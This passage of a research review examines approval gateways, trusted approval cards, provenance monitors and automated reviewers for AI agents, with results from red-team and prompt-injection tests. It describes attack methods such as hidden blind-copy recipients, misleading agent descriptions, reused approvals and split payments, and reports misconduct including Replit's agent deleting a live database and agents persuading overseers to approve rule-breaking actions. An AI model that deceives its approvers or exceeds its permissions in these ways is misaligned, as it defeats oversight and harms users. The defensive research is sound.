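ASU places a gateway on a separate machine, between the agent and the services it uses. The agent can send requests to the gateway but can't reach its rules or its storage. A request that needs approval goes through six steps:

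1. The gateway turns the tool call into a fixed record. This lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as sending, paying or deleting), every argument with its type, and every recipient, account, web address or file the action would touch. The agent's description is not part of the record.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes.
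3. It stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens an approval page on their phone, where the gateway shows a card built from the stored record.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device.
6. The agent comes back with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored record.

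The digest of the record Δ is *h* = H(Δ), where H is a standard hash function. The phone signs a value computed from *h*, the reference number, a one-time random number and the digest of any standing permission the user grants with the same click. The signature therefore cannot be used for any other call.

If the user approves read access for Dana and a compromised agent then submits a call for edit access, the digests don't match and the gateway runs nothing. If the agent submits only the reference number, the gateway runs the call it stored, so the agent can't alter it. The idea comes from payments, where European rules tie the code that approves a remote payment to the amount and payee the customer sees. Changing either invalidates the code.

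The digest protects the user only if the record captures the whole effect. One file can have several path names, and a link's name can suggest the wrong file, so ASU writes paths out in full and follows links where it can. If a tool has a fixed list of allowed arguments, the gateway refuses any call that contains an unlisted one. A call can include only one amount, so a second figure can't make a large payment look small. Calls to tools without such a list always trigger a prompt.

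In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks that take place after the user has approved something. The agent changed the arguments, used an approval a second time, extended a standing permission to a new recipient, or swapped the file behind a link. Each attack succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or session, and none succeeded against ASU. This is expected, because an approval that names one exact call can't be used for another. That makes effect binding the most dependable of these controls, and it works even if the user isn't paying attention. But it will still run a harmful call that the user approved by mistake.

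Several groups have arrived at much the same mechanism. Kodathala and colleagues, who don't claim to have invented it, found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit already binds approvals in this way. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that puts the proposed action into a standard form, checks that someone has authorized exactly that action, and uses up the permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) adds a rule for exceptions. When a person approves a transaction beyond the agent's usual limits, those limits still apply to the next transaction.

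### What the trusted card shows

Binding settles which action runs. The card has to tell the user what that action is, and ASU builds it by six rules.

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Put values in quotation marks and show their type | Two different calls that look the same on screen |
| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | An extra recipient in a field that nobody reads |
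| Replace invisible characters with visible markers and shorten long values | Blank space that pushes part of a command out of view |
| Keep argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section | A field named to resemble one of the host's own labels |
| Flag commands that contain program code | Harmful code inside an ordinary-looking command |
| Collapse the agent's explanation and mark it untrusted | A misleading summary that passes for the host's own text |

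The card also flags a recipient the user hasn't dealt with before. Together, these rules address most omissions and much of the vague or soothing language, because the host fills in the facts. An invented deadline can appear only in the collapsed box.

A card can follow all six rules and still not show the user what a command will do. ASU flags code typed directly into a command, but for a script stored in a file, like the setup script in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the card would show little more than the script's name.

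### The email with a hidden copy

The published example is the email mentioned earlier, in which a compromised agent adds a blind-copy recipient to a report for the user's boss and leaves that recipient out of its description.

| | Prompt written by the agent | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Main line | The report is going to the boss, with the subject the user asked for | "SEND to", followed by both addresses |
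| Warning | None | Two recipients, with both addresses repeated |
| Arguments | Not shown | Recipient, blind copy, subject and body |
| Agent's description | The whole prompt | In a box marked untrusted |
| Decisions of 15 language models | 15 approved | 15 refused |

Each model also saw the user's original request and was told to approve only what the user had asked for. One model approved the agent's version and gave the reason "The action matches the user's request exactly". The same model refused when it saw the card, and pointed to the recipient the user had never mentioned.

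The models that approved could not have spotted the problem from the agent's version. Even a security expert with plenty of time would have had to approve it or refuse on general suspicion. The example is therefore good evidence that a prompt needs the missing fact. It is much weaker evidence that people would use that fact, because the models had been told to compare the action with the request and had no other work to return to. Listing both addresses in the title probably gives a hurried person the best chance of noticing the difference.

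### Results with simulated approvers

For a larger test, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks. They replayed its prepared tool calls through the gateway and inserted the attacker's calls before the last important step of the user's task. This gave 609 combinations of task and attack, and in each one the agent claimed to be carrying out the step the user expected.

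Much depends on what the approver reads, as two of the simulated approvers show. One compares the whole card with the one the user's task should produce. The other accepts the agent's text as true whenever it is on screen.

| What the approver saw | Attack success if the approver compares with the task | Attack success if the approver trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
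| Trusted card with the agent's text | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card without the agent's text | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.65 for the 0.54 and 0.00 to 0.11 for the 0.03. The remaining 0.03 comes entirely from actions that the gateway's rules allowed without showing an approval card, such as fetching a web page. All of these were in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where 0.19 of the attacks still succeeded.

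Neither approver resembles a real person. The comparing approver already knows what the correct card looks like. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and treat its score as an upper bound on how well anyone could do. The trusting approver ignores accurate information a few lines away. Kodathala and colleagues also tested an approver that reads the main fields but overlooks differences at assumed rates. For example, it misses a changed name in an email address one time in five. In a separate set of scripted attacks, false descriptions fooled this approver every time when it saw only the agent's text and 10% of the time when it saw the trusted card. The 10% figure depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured in people.

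A host therefore has to decide whether to show the agent's text. The text can give a reason for the action that the call doesn't contain, but removing it changed almost none of the language models' decisions. For an approver who trusts the text, showing it cancelled the whole benefit of the card. Leaving it out of prompts for serious actions seems safer until someone tests this on people.

Showing the approver less of the call is riskier. In another version of the AgentDojo test, the agent described its actions honestly and the approver read imperfectly. When the approval card showed only the payee and amount, 20% of the attacks got through, compared with 6% for the full card. The short card left out the subject, the message and any extra recipient.

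The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer. Results were the same in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed because only ASU offered standing permissions. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, so the tests didn't measure the phone's protection against that. The phone would matter if malicious software controlled the computer, or if someone later needed proof of what the phone had signed.

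### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages an attacker could use to break a security protocol. In their model, the attacker chooses every tool call and every word of the agent's explanation. Tamarin confirmed that an action requiring approval runs only if the user has already approved it, and that each approval allows at most one execution.

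The first of these results rests on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner can register the first passkey for an account.
- The approval page shows the same action that the phone is about to sign. The page has to be honest because the part of the phone that signs has no display of its own.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the assumption about the trusted fields, an agent can describe a small payment to a friend while the record contains a large payment to a stranger. If the user believes the description and approves, the signature is still valid and covers the large payment. A company could then hold cryptographic proof of an approval that the user never meant to give, so a signed receipt shouldn't settle who was at fault.

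The assumption about the trusted fields concerns human behavior, so no protocol checker can test it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

### A card for web pages

An agent that uses a website often has no list of arguments to show the user. It clicks a button, and the site's code determines what the click does. A button labeled "Save draft" could submit a money transfer, and an ordinary approval prompt may just repeat the label.

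The control built by Irshad and colleagues reads the form behind the button, including its hidden fields and the address that will receive the data. It shows the result on a card in the browser's own interface, which the page can't restyle or cover, and makes "Deny" the default. It warns the user if the recipient or amount doesn't appear in their instructions, or if a read-only task has led to a submission. When the request leaves the browser, the software checks that important details such as the recipient and amount still match the card. This check covers less than ASU's digest, which also includes the text of a message.

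| | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Card based on the form | 0% | 78% |

The tests used 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate ones, and the figures combine results from several language models. The label-based prompt was barely better than no prompt, which is good evidence that a human approval step achieves little if an attacker can write the question.

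The 0% shows only that the flagging rules caught every attack in the set, because the simulated user refused every action the software had flagged. The simulated user also followed a different rule for each prompt, so the result isn't a pure comparison of the two, although Irshad and colleagues present it as one. With the label, it refused only if the prompt contained an alarming word that wasn't in the task, while with the card it followed the software's warning.

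The card blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but those tasks either stayed within one site or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. Someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice will often expect it to get the account number from the invoice. The software would flag that number because the user never mentioned it, and a user who refused every flagged action would reject a legitimate payment.

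### Longer cards and more refusals

A fuller card takes longer to read, as the 80-person study by Hossain and colleagues showed, and it gives an approver more to object to. Kodathala and colleagues found that language models refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the trusted card and none when they saw the agent's description. Most of those refusals came from placeholder text in the test messages, which the models reasonably objected to because the messages should have contained a report. People are likely to refuse harmless requests for similar reasons if a host shows them internal codes or half-formatted text where they expect to see their own email.

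With simulated approvers, ASU completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and refused none of their steps. The approvers knew what a correct card should contain, so this result is weak evidence of how often people would refuse good requests. The number of prompts is more useful. It averaged 0.75 per task, so a user would see a card on most tasks but would rarely face the dozens in a row that a coding agent can produce.

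### Limits on repeated requests

Unlike the runtimes measured in the audit, ASU limits repeated requests by default:

- Each session can have only one card waiting for an answer, and each user can have three across all sessions.
- Identical requests become a single card.
- A session can make at most six calls a minute.
- After three refusals, the gateway stops accepting requests from that source.

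Kodathala and colleagues tested these limits with an agent that could send up to 30 different harmful requests in one session, so merging duplicates did not stop it. They used the simulated approver that overlooks differences at assumed rates. The agent eventually got an approval every time without the limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them, depending on the settings.

The limits didn't do more because a few chances are often enough when the approver makes frequent mistakes. An attacker who gets *n* independent chances against an approver who wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of requests succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in five, the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time with 30 chances and 49% of the time with three. To reduce the success rate with three chances to 5%, the approver would have to wrongly accept fewer than one request in 50. So a lockout after three refusals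 helps most when the prompts are already good. With real people, the chances aren't independent. A second suspicious request could make someone more alert, or it could wear them down, as happened to the Uber contractor.

A lockout may also stop an agent from asking for anything after a user turns down three clumsy but harmless suggestions. Locking after a single refusal would be stricter, but users would probably respond by approving requests they doubted.

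An attacker can also avoid the prompts by splitting one large action into small ones. In another test, an agent made ten payments of $50, each below the approval threshold. Splitting the payments always worked when the gateway checked each one separately, and never when it kept a running total. By default, ASU prompts the user again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, whatever standing permissions the user has given.

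### Asking less often

Limits on the volume of approval prompts mainly defend against a hostile agent. An honest agent can also tire its user, and in that case the remedy is to require fewer approvals.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated a gateway that asks users to approve an agent's actions, assuming that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees was slightly better, at 31%, but actions that no longer triggered a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The order of the three policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Yan's participants didn't become more careful when they saw fewer prompts, which is a reason not to count on the fatigue assumption. The simulation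 still shows that removing a prompt is safe only if something else limits the action it covered.

A sandbox can provide that limit. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's version, describes setting boundaries in advance on which files the agent can reach and which network addresses it can contact, so that it doesn't have to ask before each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says both boundaries are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out private files such as login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox.

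Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. A sandbox's advantage over an approval prompt is that it works the same way at the end of a long session as at the start. However, it only restricts what runs inside it. According to Claude Code's documentation, the sandbox for commands doesn't contain the agent's own file tools or any connected MCP servers, which run directly on the user's computer. An agent that can contact any outside address can also leak anything it can read. Sending an email or making a payment requires outside access, so these actions will usually still need a prompt.

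The boundary also has to be in the right place. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work in July 2025. They trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to the live system.

For actions a sandbox can't contain, the host must decide when to ask the user. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest ranking actions by whether the user can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The host first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and asks a person about the rest. They present this as a design pattern and don't test it, but they note that a coarse ranking blocks safe actions and a very detailed one is hard to maintain.

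A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its action can be undone. How serious it is to delete a file, for example, depends on whether there is a backup. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* didn't judge risk by the type of action alone, and the study recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from a mistake. Some actions are only partly reversible. The user in the brochure example can withdraw Dana's access but can't take back the copies she has already made.

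The host should work out the ranking itself. In one of ASU's scripted tests, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to save something to memory. The gateway's rules allowed memory writes that a user had requested, so the claim was enough to avoid a prompt.

Standing permissions can remove repeated questions about similar actions if "similar" is strictly defined. When an ASU user ticks "allow similar", the gateway fixes most arguments at their approved values, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses. Only a capped amount and some free text of limited length can vary. The permission applies to one tool in one session, for a set number of uses, and then expires. Yan describes a research system called Conleash that likewise reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

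*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed mandate that lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval and when the mandate ends. Each later action carries a mark showing whether the agent acted under the mandate or a person approved that specific action. Someone investigating a mistake could then tell the two apart, which is impossible when a log records only "approved".

Even a tightly bounded permission increases the harm a careless approval can do. In the test where an agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient, offering "allow similar" lowered attack success from 0.20 to zero for the approver that read the main fields. But for an approver that accepted 30% of prompts without reading them, it raised attack success from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered later uses. A host might therefore withhold the option when someone has just approved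 several prompts within a second or two of each other.

### Checking what the steps add up to

All of these controls assess an action mainly by the call's contents. They wouldn't help the user who told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, because a trusted card would correctly show a permitted file going to a permitted recipient. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for such cases. It supplies the facts for the linked prompt they tested on people and can also block actions by itself.

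The monitor records each tool call and its effects without reading the agent's account of them. It also tracks where files come from. If the agent makes a new file from several others, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

L(new file) ⊇ L(source 1) ∪ L(source 2) ∪ …

Here L is the set of origins. The rule is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a source without copying anything from it. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown", so that missing records don't count as evidence of safety.

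To measure detection, the researchers prepared 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction and 120 matching points at which it wasn't. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 95% of the violations that were visible in the call itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers switched off its memory of earlier steps, the second figure fell to 20%, which is strong evidence that the monitor relied on that history to detect them.

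Another test compared approving every request with letting the monitor block anything it marked as a violation or unknown. Two small language models served as agents.

| | Agent based on Llama-3.1-8B | Agent based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions carried out, everything approved | 52 of 120 runs (43.3%) | 58 of 120 runs (48.3%) |
| Unsafe actions carried out, monitor blocking | 6 of 120 runs (5.0%) | 7 of 120 runs (5.8%) |
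| Harmless tasks completed, everything approved | 104 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed, monitor blocking | 100 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The reduction is large and nearly the same for both agents, but the tests came from only 24 attack templates, repeated with variations. Attacks adapted to the monitor lowered its detection rate to 75%. The tests also gave the monitor a complete record of what the agents did. With part of that record hidden, the monitor detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks because so many actions came back as "unknown". The partial record may be the more realistic test, since a real user's agent may work through several companies' tools, some of which report little about what they did.

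False alarms would also matter more outside the benchmark. The monitor would have stopped 7 of the 120 legitimate actions, five as violations and two as unknown. If one important action in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates held, it would stop about 58 legitimate actions for every harmful one. Ordinary work may be easier to judge than cases designed to resemble attacks, but a monitor that blocked even a third as many would annoy some people into turning it off.

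Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to the user, with a plain statement of what the monitor couldn't establish. In their detection test, users would have received 8 questions in 240 decisions. Users would then decide the cases where the software's judgment is least certain, but they may be no better able to resolve them, since they can say what they wanted but often can't say where a file's contents came from.

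The monitor's summaries bring back part of the problem that the trusted card was meant to solve. The user now relies on the monitor's, rather than the agent's, description of the combined effect of the earlier steps. A confident mistake in that summary could mislead the user as effectively as a false description from the agent, and perhaps more so, because it carries the host's authority. Hossain and colleagues address this by linking each statement to the recorded events behind it so that the user can check it, but people who are approving requests quickly will seldom open the links.

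## Tests of automated reviewers

Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code is called auto mode, and OpenAI's reviewer for Codex is called Auto-review. An automated reviewer doesn't become less attentive after 50 requests, but it can misjudge what the user wanted, and misleading text can affect it.

### How auto mode decides

Many tool calls never reach auto mode's reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder, which the user can inspect afterward. Most of the remaining calls go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

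Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages, its descriptions of the calls or the tool results. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Removing tool results also keeps out hostile instructions from web pages and files. A trusted card that leaves out the agent's text uses the same idea.

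Anthropic tried two alternative reviewers. One also read the agent's messages and tool results, and it did worse on a set of real overreach cases. The other read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because it wasn't given their requests.

Leaving out tool results makes some actions harder for the reviewer to judge. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number. The reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

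*Permission modes*, in Anthropic's current documentation, lists one more input to the reviewer, a file called CLAUDE.md that holds standing instructions for the agent. An instruction there such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the reviewer. The file often comes with a project, so someone other than the user may have written it. Anthropic's servers now carry out the review in many sessions, but the documentation lists the reviewer's inputs only for reviews that Claude Code requests itself.

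Anthropic described the review in March as having two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags a call, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and can overturn the block.

The reviewer's rules have a fixed order of precedence, which Anthropic sets out in its configuration guide:

1. Hard-deny rules block an action no matter what the user has said. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, which means sending private code, passwords or other sensitive data outside the trusted environment.
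2. Soft-deny rules block other dangerous actions, such as deploying to a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk or overwriting a project's shared history with a "force push".
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules.
4. A specific request from the user overrides any soft-deny rule that still applies.

The user has to ask for a force push specifically, as in "force-push this branch", because a general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize one. Such an approval normally covers one action. To run a command that a hard-deny rule blocks, the user has to leave auto mode or run it personally.

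Users can also set limits in conversation. If they write "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until they lift the limit. But when a conversation gets long, Claude Code condenses it, and the message with the limit may disappear. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that needs a firm guarantee.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries another approach. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. When the reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

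### How Auto-review differs

Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Manual approval would have required a prompt for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

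| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| Reviewer model | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of April 2026 |
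| On by default | Yes, in most interactive sessions | No |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does, so it could find out where the job number in the earlier example came from. But it also reads both kinds of text that Anthropic removes, so a misleading explanation or a hostile web page can reach it directly. Anthropic found that such text made its reviewer worse, but it tested only its own model on a small set of cases, so the result doesn't settle which design is safer.

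The companies also differ on whether users should have to turn the reviewer on. Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it is the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

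Some sessions still start in Manual mode, where Claude Code asks the user for approval. These include sessions with unsupported models, sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, and sessions of users who have chosen Manual as their default. From version 2.1.302, automated runs with no person present also start in Manual mode. In those runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it.

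In Manual mode, the approval prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it both approves the command and hands most later decisions to the reviewer.

According to OpenAI, the user is the default reviewer in Codex. OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions guide, *权限*, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

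### Error rates in the companies' own tests

Anthropic's March account gives the most detailed error rates for auto mode, but they are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reviewer's model and rules have since changed.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
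| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. If 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and these rates hold, the fast filter alone would miss about 7 dangerous actions and block nearly 8,500 harmless ones. With both stages, the reviewer would miss 17 dangerous actions and block about 400 harmless ones. About 10 of those 17 misses would come from the second stage overturning correct blocks.

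The 17% figure is also imprecise because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for an automated reviewer to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

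OpenAI tested its reviewer, Auto-review, mainly on synthetic cases. It caught 90.3% of the overreach and 99.3% of the prompt injections. The injection figure covers only attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, it fell to 90.2%. They say that Auto-review rated most of the additional misses as not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed. Its miss rate for overreach, about 10%, isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because the test cases were different.

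To test whether Auto-review disrupts ordinary work, Trębacz and colleagues gave it real requests that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This shows that it rarely interrupts people, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because users who click by reflex also approve harmful requests.

Anthropic also reports that at its customer Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which it calls evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms could produce the same figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls and the errors were independent, about 10% of 26-call sessions would include a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10).

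Anthropic also describes some blocks that look valuable. In one of its own sessions, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second upload and asked the user what to do.

### Tests by outside researchers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test, including one that inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

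Apollo retested the reviewer with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer, so it could overstate the improvement, though the results on unseen attacks suggest not by much. If the reviewer originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, these changes would have left it missing about 8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%).

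Anthropic published these rates, and Apollo's own account doesn't include any. Neither company says how many harmless actions the reviewer blocked before and after the changes, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall. Anthropic warns against using the 7% as an estimate for ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

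Apollo also raises two questions that would remain even with a lower miss rate. One is whether a reviewer should step in when an agent writes a risky change or wait until someone runs or publishes it. Stepping in early blocks harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. The other is what it means for a user to authorize an action during a task that runs for hours or days.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. The researchers used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the current versions on July 17, 2026.

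| | Attacks that succeeded with the automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero result shows little about what auto mode adds. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, the reviewer and the scanner that checks tool results for hostile instructions could have prevented only about two attacks, because the models resisted nearly all of them without that help.

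The reviewer may have made more of a difference in Codex, where successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42 of 720. But Full Access, the Codex mode without a reviewer, also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole drop. When both products used a reviewer, the difference between them probably came more from the underlying models than from the reviewers, since the Claude models did better without a reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one.

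Repeating each scenario ten times also makes the zero look more precise than it is. If none of 72 independent scenarios succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 4%. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

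Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than auto mode itself. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it gets past the reviewer. Within weeks of the change of default, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's command.

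### How text affects model reviewers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers, and the results show how much a reviewer's decisions depend on what it reads. Each model judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests, each in three forms: the agent's description alone, the trusted card with the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted, and the card without the explanation.

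| | Agent's description | Trusted card with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |
| Range across models | 0% | 0% to 39% |

Better models wouldn't solve the problem in the first column, because some harmful and harmless descriptions were identical. From the description alone, the models caught none of the requests that had an extra recipient, a false account of the action or padding that hid part of the call, but they caught all of them with the card. They caught 96% of the look-alike web addresses even from the description, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address there.

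The models refused harmless requests 103 times, and in 88 of those refusals they cited placeholder text in the test items that only the card showed. Without those 88 refusals, they would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests. The placeholder text explains little of the improvement in catching harm. Even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of harmful requests with the card.

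The researchers built all 34 requests by hand, and a real agent's requests would vary more. In this small set, removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of the 34 decisions for any model.

That result doesn't show that reviewers resist persuasion in general. In the study by Smith and colleagues, agents told to change an overseer's mind could turn refusals into approvals. Kodathala and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which agents' justifications made automated monitors more likely to approve rule-breaking actions. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) found in a controlled comparison that appeals to an earlier agreement led agents to make more unauthorized requests, though the comparison used only one small model and two fictional tasks. A host that removes the agent's text from the reviewer's input avoids most of this risk,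 but the reviewer loses some context.

### Whether a reviewer should replace the person

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the human testers caught 13.6%. This is the strongest evidence for replacing the human reviewer with an automated one. The comparison of flagged sessions also favored auto mode, but that comparison has the weaknesses described earlier. Many users had already switched off some or all of their prompts, so for them the alternative to an automated reviewer is often no review.

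Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request, who would be giving up their own judgment for a reviewer that sometimes makes mistakes. None of the tests shows how many users read every request.

An automated reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent it reviews. By default, a Claude model reviews Claude's actions, and an OpenAI model reviews Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the roles separate because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval request as an obstacle. Separate roles remove that pressure from the reviewer, but two models with similar training could still misunderstand the same command. None of the published tests described here measured how often the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake.

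A shared reviewer also makes errors more predictable. Users fail in different ways and at different times, but an attack that gets past a product's default reviewer may work against everyone who uses it. OpenAI says its own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and it doesn't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also can't detect harm that stays inside the sandbox, or a model that hides its aim behind a request that looks harmless.

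Another objection is that only the user knows what they meant. Anthropic's analysis supports this, since most of the misses it examined came from mistakes about consent. But people don't always act on what they want. Yan's participants sometimes approved kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. A reviewer could use the person's knowledge by asking only when consent was ambiguous, although it would have to recognize the ambiguity.

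The companies that sell the agents also supply the reviewers and have published most of the evidence for them. These companies benefit when agents work longer without stopping. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The difference may partly reflect who chose to use auto mode, but it shows why a company would want to reduce prompts even if safety stayed the same.

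Responding to Anthropic's announcement, Willison asked for more independent confirmation of its claims about prompt injection, which worries him more than an agent's accidental mistakes. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running an outside software package that steals data but looks like a normal part of a project's setup. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

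Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A user can do this without leaving auto mode by adding an "ask" rule, which forces an approval prompt for a chosen kind of command, such as sending code to a shared repository. The rule matches the command as written, so it can miss a command that does the same thing but is written differently. For a stricter check, Anthropic advises adding a small program that inspects the whole command before it runs.

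## Classifiers that detect manipulative wording

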